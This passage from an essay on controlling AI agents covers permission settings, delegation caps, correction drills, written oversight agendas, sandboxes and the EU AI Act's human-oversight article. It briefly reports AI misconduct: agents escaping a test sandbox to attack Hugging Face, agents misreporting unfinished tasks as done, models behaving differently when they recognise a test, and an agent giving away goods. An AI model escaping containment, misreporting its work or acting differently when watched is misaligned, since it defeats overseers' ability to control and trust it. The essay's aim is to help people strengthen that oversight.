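After the last result, the user needs a harder task, in which the quickest fix requires editing the billing code. The user can also reword the instruction. If "do not edit the payments folder" works much worse than the original wording, although the folder holds the same code, the agent is responding to a particular phrase and may miss the user's reason for the instruction.

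Twenty clean runs are still weak evidence. Even if the agent never breaks the rule in them, its true rate of breaking it could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. An enforced limit needs fewer tests, because the software applies a standing rule the same way every time. One attempt at the forbidden command shows whether the rule blocks it, though other commands may have the same effect.

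Citing earlier work, Yan applies a similar standard to permission settings, which is that an interface is useful only if it changes what the agent ends up doing. The "never" and "allow" rules in Yan's experiment met this standard because they determined what happened. Under the "ask" rules, which covered most of the overreach, the outcome depended on how people answered the prompts.

An agent can also pass this test on single actions and fail it over a week. Baum and colleagues draw on a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on one action, and distal reasons, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge correctly and still ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but most of the people it turns down are students,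 whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. To test for this, the leader could tell the agent that students come first and compare its refusals in the week before with those in the week after.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, makes it a priority to develop evaluations that still work in that case. A user can reduce the problem by changing a setting during ordinary low-stakes work and comparing the logs from before and after.

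### List the worst outcomes still permitted

To make this list, the user ignores the goal and every instructed limit and writes down the worst the fast layer could do within the enforced limits alone. The tank's flow controller could hold the valve open until the high-level switch cuts the feed, or keep it shut until the tank is empty. The list therefore includes an empty tank but not an overflow. If a pump downstream would burn out without liquid, the engineer also needs a low-level switch.

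The list for an agent that maintains an online shop might look like this:

| What the agent can do | Worst outcome still permitted | Whether somebody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the project folder | Destroys work that nobody has saved elsewhere | No |
| Spend up to 100 dollars | Wastes 100 dollars | Rarely |
| Read the customer list and send web requests | Sends the customer list to a stranger | No |
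| Run commands on the live database | Deletes every order | Only from a backup |

The third row combines two permissions that would do much less harm separately. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, so checking them one at a time would miss most of the possible combinations.

The list also has to start from what the agent's passwords and connections can reach, because the names of its tools may be misleading. Yan's classifier labels tools by consequence, but it relies on descriptions supplied by whoever runs the tool, and Yan warns that a compromised tool could hide what it does behind a harmless description. Owners can also be wrong about their own systems. Anthropic believed its agents had no internet access, so a list it wrote from memory would have left out attacks on real companies. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the mistake.

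The list of situations in which limits have to apply can't always be completed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that control requires either limits defined in advance or a person's immediate judgement. A fuel injector pump works too fast for human supervision, but its engineers can describe every situation in which its limits have to apply. If the context changes or the system's range of action has no bounds, they think it is impossible to design controls that limit failures. A user who keeps finding new situations to add to the list should therefore remove permissions or stay involved while the agent works.

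### Measure whether a correction arrives in time

The longest safe interval between reviews depends on how long a person takes to notice a fault and stop it. People can measure this with a drill in which a colleague plants a harmless fault, such as an agent that writes files to the wrong folder, without warning the supervisor. The colleague records when the supervisor notices the fault, decides what to do and succeeds in stopping the agent. The slowest drill matters more than the average. A supervisor who has to stop a fault within 20 minutes fails the test if one of ten drills takes 26 minutes, even if the average is nine.

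A correction can also be a new setting, and then the drill has to include the time the setting takes to reach the agent. Baum and colleagues call this requirement modifiability. Suppose a user adds a rule at noon, but the agent read its instructions at nine and will not read them again until the next day. Late that afternoon, the user finds that the agent has been breaking the rule and may wrongly conclude that it ignores rules, when it has not yet seen this one.

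*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis, explains why emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic stop, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none once an agent has emailed a confidential file.

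Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Their report describes a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first slows the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts the agent down permanently. Each step needs its own drill, and so does reversal, because restoring a database may take two days even if the agent stops within a second.

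### Who decides at a permission prompt

A person may have the final say on every action and still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority usually goes to whoever has the information.

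In their model, a principal and an agent look for the best of several projects, some of which would be disastrous. The principal learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal chooses the project. An uninformed principal would not risk picking at random, so the principal approves the agent's proposal if the agent has found a good project. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. With *E* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.9, the agent in effect decides 72 per cent of the time, although the principal keeps the right to refuse.

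Approving without checking can be sensible in this model, as long as the agent's proposals are better on average than doing nothing. The same applies to permission prompts. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly, and one request in a thousand would do damage that takes an hour to repair. If someone approved everything unread, repairs would take an average of 3.6 seconds per request, so reading is not worthwhile, even if it would catch every harmful request. If the damage took eight hours to repair, the average would be 29 seconds and reading would be worthwhile.

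Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload and urgent decisions. Both are common when people answer prompts while trying to finish something else. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers had formal authority over every command but seldom refused a dangerous one.

Part of the theory applies poorly to AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, more authority encourages a subordinate to look harder for good projects, but an AI agent does not need that incentive. Baum and colleagues also reject the usual assumption that the agent has its own interests that conflict with the principal's. They replace it with misalignment and drift, meaning dispositions that depart from what the principal has specified.

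### What a limit does to a biased agent

A standard model of delegation shows how much discretion to leave an agent with such a tendency. Bengt Holmström developed this approach in the 1970s and 1980s, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek generalised it in *Optimal Delegation* (2008).

Suppose an agent decides how much of the purchase price to refund to each customer who complains. The right refund is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full price. The agent can tell what the right refund is, but the company can't. The agent also tends to give *b* more than it should. The company's loss on each refund is the square of the gap between the actual and the right amount.

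The company has three options:

- **Full delegation.** The agent always gives *b* too much, so the loss is *b*².
- **One fixed order.** The company tells the agent to refund half the price every time. The bias disappears, but so does the agent's knowledge, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.
- **A cap.** The agent adds its usual *b* until it reaches a maximum refund *c*, and then gives *c*.

With a cap, the average loss is

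*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The first part comes from customers the cap doesn't affect, and the rest from those who receive exactly *c*. Lowering the cap reduces excessive refunds but makes others too small. The two effects balance when *c* = 1 − *b*, which makes the loss *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias *b* | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with one fixed order | Refunds that the cap affects |
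|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | All |

When the bias is small, the company does best by leaving the agent almost free. At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is slightly worse than a fixed order, but a cap is better than either. At a bias of 0.5, the agent always wants to refund at least half the price, so the best cap is the same as the fixed order.

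A cap prevents the largest refunds but leaves the bias in smaller ones. With *b* at 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the agent no longer refunds more than the full price. But in 80 per cent of cases it still refunds too much, by a tenth of the full price, and these cases account for about 92 per cent of the remaining loss. Reducing the bias can lower the loss more than any cap. If clearer instructions cut the bias from 0.3 to 0.2, the loss without a cap would be 0.040, compared with 0.054 under the best cap with the original bias.

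Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real agent with this kind of bias. Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Better models and oversight tools improved the results in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A cap on the value of any one gift would have prevented the PlayStation giveaway, but not the losses from many small discounts.

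The model assumes that the company knows the bias, which a user of an AI agent seldom does. A cap based on a wrong estimate can be worse than no cap. This happens if the company sets the cap at 0.7 because it expects a bias of 0.3, and the real bias is 0.1. The loss is then 0.015. If the company instead sets the cap at 0.9 and the real bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.063, which is more than the 0.054 under the best cap but well below the 0.090 without one. When nobody knows the bias, a loose cap is therefore less likely than a strict one to be worse than no cap. This is a reason to prefer loose limits only for harms as mild as a refund that is slightly too large. For an irreversible harm, a strict limit may be worth the useful work it prevents.

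The model also assumes that the agent obeys the cap. That is reasonable if the payment system rejects any refund above 0.9. If the cap is only a sentence in the prompt, the agent may ignore it, and the company would then have delegated fully without knowing it. An agent might also keep the refund within the cap but add a gift voucher, so the company has to cap everything of value the agent can give away.

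### Control written down in advance

The delegation model reduces the company's wishes to one number for each customer. Baum and colleagues think that people should write down much more. Checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing totals afterwards catches harm too late. They therefore propose a written agenda, which they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the research leader's correspondence agent, it might include these entries:

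| Part of the agenda | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first | Answer routine mail and keep the calendar workable |
| Authorisation boundaries | Actions, data and people that are out of bounds | Send no unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and duties to weigh when no rule decides | Students depend on regular supervision |
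| Escalation triggers | When to stop and ask | A second refusal to the same student within a month |

The agenda does not have to be complete, because new facts can always overturn a sensible rule. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists until one comes from a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. The leader therefore inspects the agent's work, finds what the agenda left out and revises the agenda.

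One objection to this proposal is that it could create an illusion of control. Agendas and inspection records look like oversight even if nobody uses them, and an organisation could keep them only to satisfy a regulator. Baum and colleagues reply that their approach makes the illusion easier to identify, because a real agenda gives reasons that people can question, inspection covers patterns across many actions, and the person in charge has to answer for the results even if the paperwork is in order. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion. It can be convincing, since Yan's participants reported high control even in the group that blocked least. Changing one entry in the agenda and checking whether the next week's work changes would give better evidence of control than any record of inspections.

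Manheim and Homewood would dispute the word "oversight" here. They define control as operational measures taken before or during a system's work to prevent failures, and oversight as work done afterwards, or through policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. By these definitions, setting goals, limits and modes is control, and reading yesterday's log is oversight. Preventive oversight also needs control, because an alert can't prevent a failure unless somebody can act on it.

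The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how far anyone can rely on a written agenda. Manheim and Homewood consider control in advance sufficient only if someone has defined the limits for every relevant scenario; otherwise, a person has to keep judging. Baum and colleagues accept that their agenda will always be incomplete and rely on escalation triggers to bring the person back, so their approach depends on the triggers firing when they should. A count of refusals can work as a trigger because software outside the agent can keep it, but "Ask me if you are unsure" works only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty.

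Baum and colleagues do not claim that today's systems meet their conditions. They cite a study of live agents that found eleven ways of failing, including reporting tasks as finished when they were not. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and the technology can't support it, people should postpone using them. For lower-risk agents the agenda is still useful, but the leader has to find time to inspect and revise it.

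### Sandboxes and chosen points of approval

The journalist Timothy Lee is more optimistic. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he argues that the methods organisations use to supervise people will also work for agents. But permission prompts did not help him much, because he often did not understand the actions Claude Code proposed, grew tired of approving commands, and gave it blanket permission for many.

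Lee prefers the principle of least privilege, which gives each worker access only to what the job requires. This is easier with agents than with employees because each task can have its own copy of the agent in a sandbox with only the necessary files. People review the result before it leaves the sandbox. For software, the review can include automated tests, a check by an experienced developer and a release to perhaps one per cent of users.

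In a 2024 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checks. Lee replies that banks and hospitals already accept slower work in return for fewer serious mistakes. Physical work also limits how fast large projects can go. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year, a week spent reviewing the design adds little to the total time.

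One reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and that human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. After Lee wrote, OpenAI's agents got past the barrier around their test and attacked Hugging Face, which supports the first half of the objection. Their escape shows that a sandbox needs testing as agents improve, but not that an ordinary coding agent would escape, because those agents were running a hacking test with the usual safeguards off. Lee's separation of proposal, review and execution also suits software and factories better than email, where the agent's work goes straight to other people.

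In their report's section on agents, Bengio and colleagues propose that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, rather than review everything or only the result. The report cites Singapore's guidance, which lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's sample suggests, and the agent takes 720 actions an hour, approving only the irreversible ones would mean about six prompts an hour instead of 720.

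The report also recommends relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This fits the delegation model, in which the best cap rises as the bias falls, but proving reliability takes a lot of work. An agent that completes 100 tasks without a serious error could still have an error rate as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Its record also may not carry over to new conditions, as Yue found when her email agent moved from a test inbox to her real one.

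Approval points also give an attacker a target. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Their principles for agents cover systems that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but the report says they do not address an agent that works as engineered and pursues the wrong goals.

### Why two experiments disagree about human judgement

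Approval at chosen points depends on how well people judge single actions. Yan's participants blocked 59.6 per cent of overreach when they reviewed every action, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The two experiments differed in several ways that can explain the gap:

| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 adults who did not work in software | 1,053 professional testers |
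| Their job | To supervise the assistant | To complete coding work |
| Requests that deserved refusal | 7 of 18 | One planted command per session |
| What they read | A description of the action | A command |
| Preparation | Judged two examples in each of four categories | Did not know what the study measured |

More than a third of the requests that Yan's participants judged went beyond the task, and examples at the start had shown them what to look for. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had good reason to expect that each prompt would be as harmless as the last. Some of them may never have read the dangerous command, in which case its danger could not have affected their decision.

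Fatigue explains little of the gap, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules saw fewer prompts but were no more careful. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent also depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to permission prompts that interrupt someone's programming, and the higher one to a person whose only job is to supervise and who reads plain descriptions. Bengio and colleagues recommend putting a few requests about consequential actions to someone who knows the system, which neither experiment tested. To find out why the figures differ, a researcher could give the same kinds of people the same actions and vary whether they have other work, how rare the harmful requests are, and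 whether they see a description or a command. Until then, 60 per cent is an optimistic estimate of how many harmful actions people would stop when asked for approval at chosen points, and even that would let two in five through. An enforced limit is safer for irreversible actions, wherever the work allows one.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for areas such as education and the administration of justice. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

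- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item resembles a drill for stopping the agent in time, but a system can have a stop button even if no one has measured how long people take to press it. The list does not explicitly require the provider to show that changing an instruction changes the system's behavior.

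Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 14 a poor fit for agents because it assumes that people can understand the system's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. Baum and colleagues think their written agenda can meet the requirement, because people can look for "unexpected performance" in patterns across many actions as well as in single ones.

They also differ over deployers, the organisations that use the system. A deployer must assign oversight to competent people and take suitable measures to follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. Baum and colleagues think that writing and maintaining the agenda could fall under the duty to follow instructions. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a provider could supply every control that Article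 14 requires and a deployer could leave them unused.

No regulator will settle this soon. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and it is often unclear which systems count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. Their example is an agent that trains employees at work, which may or may not fall under the Act's education category. An agent that sorts email or repairs a web page will usually fall outside Article 14, so whoever chooses its settings has to decide how thoroughly to test them.
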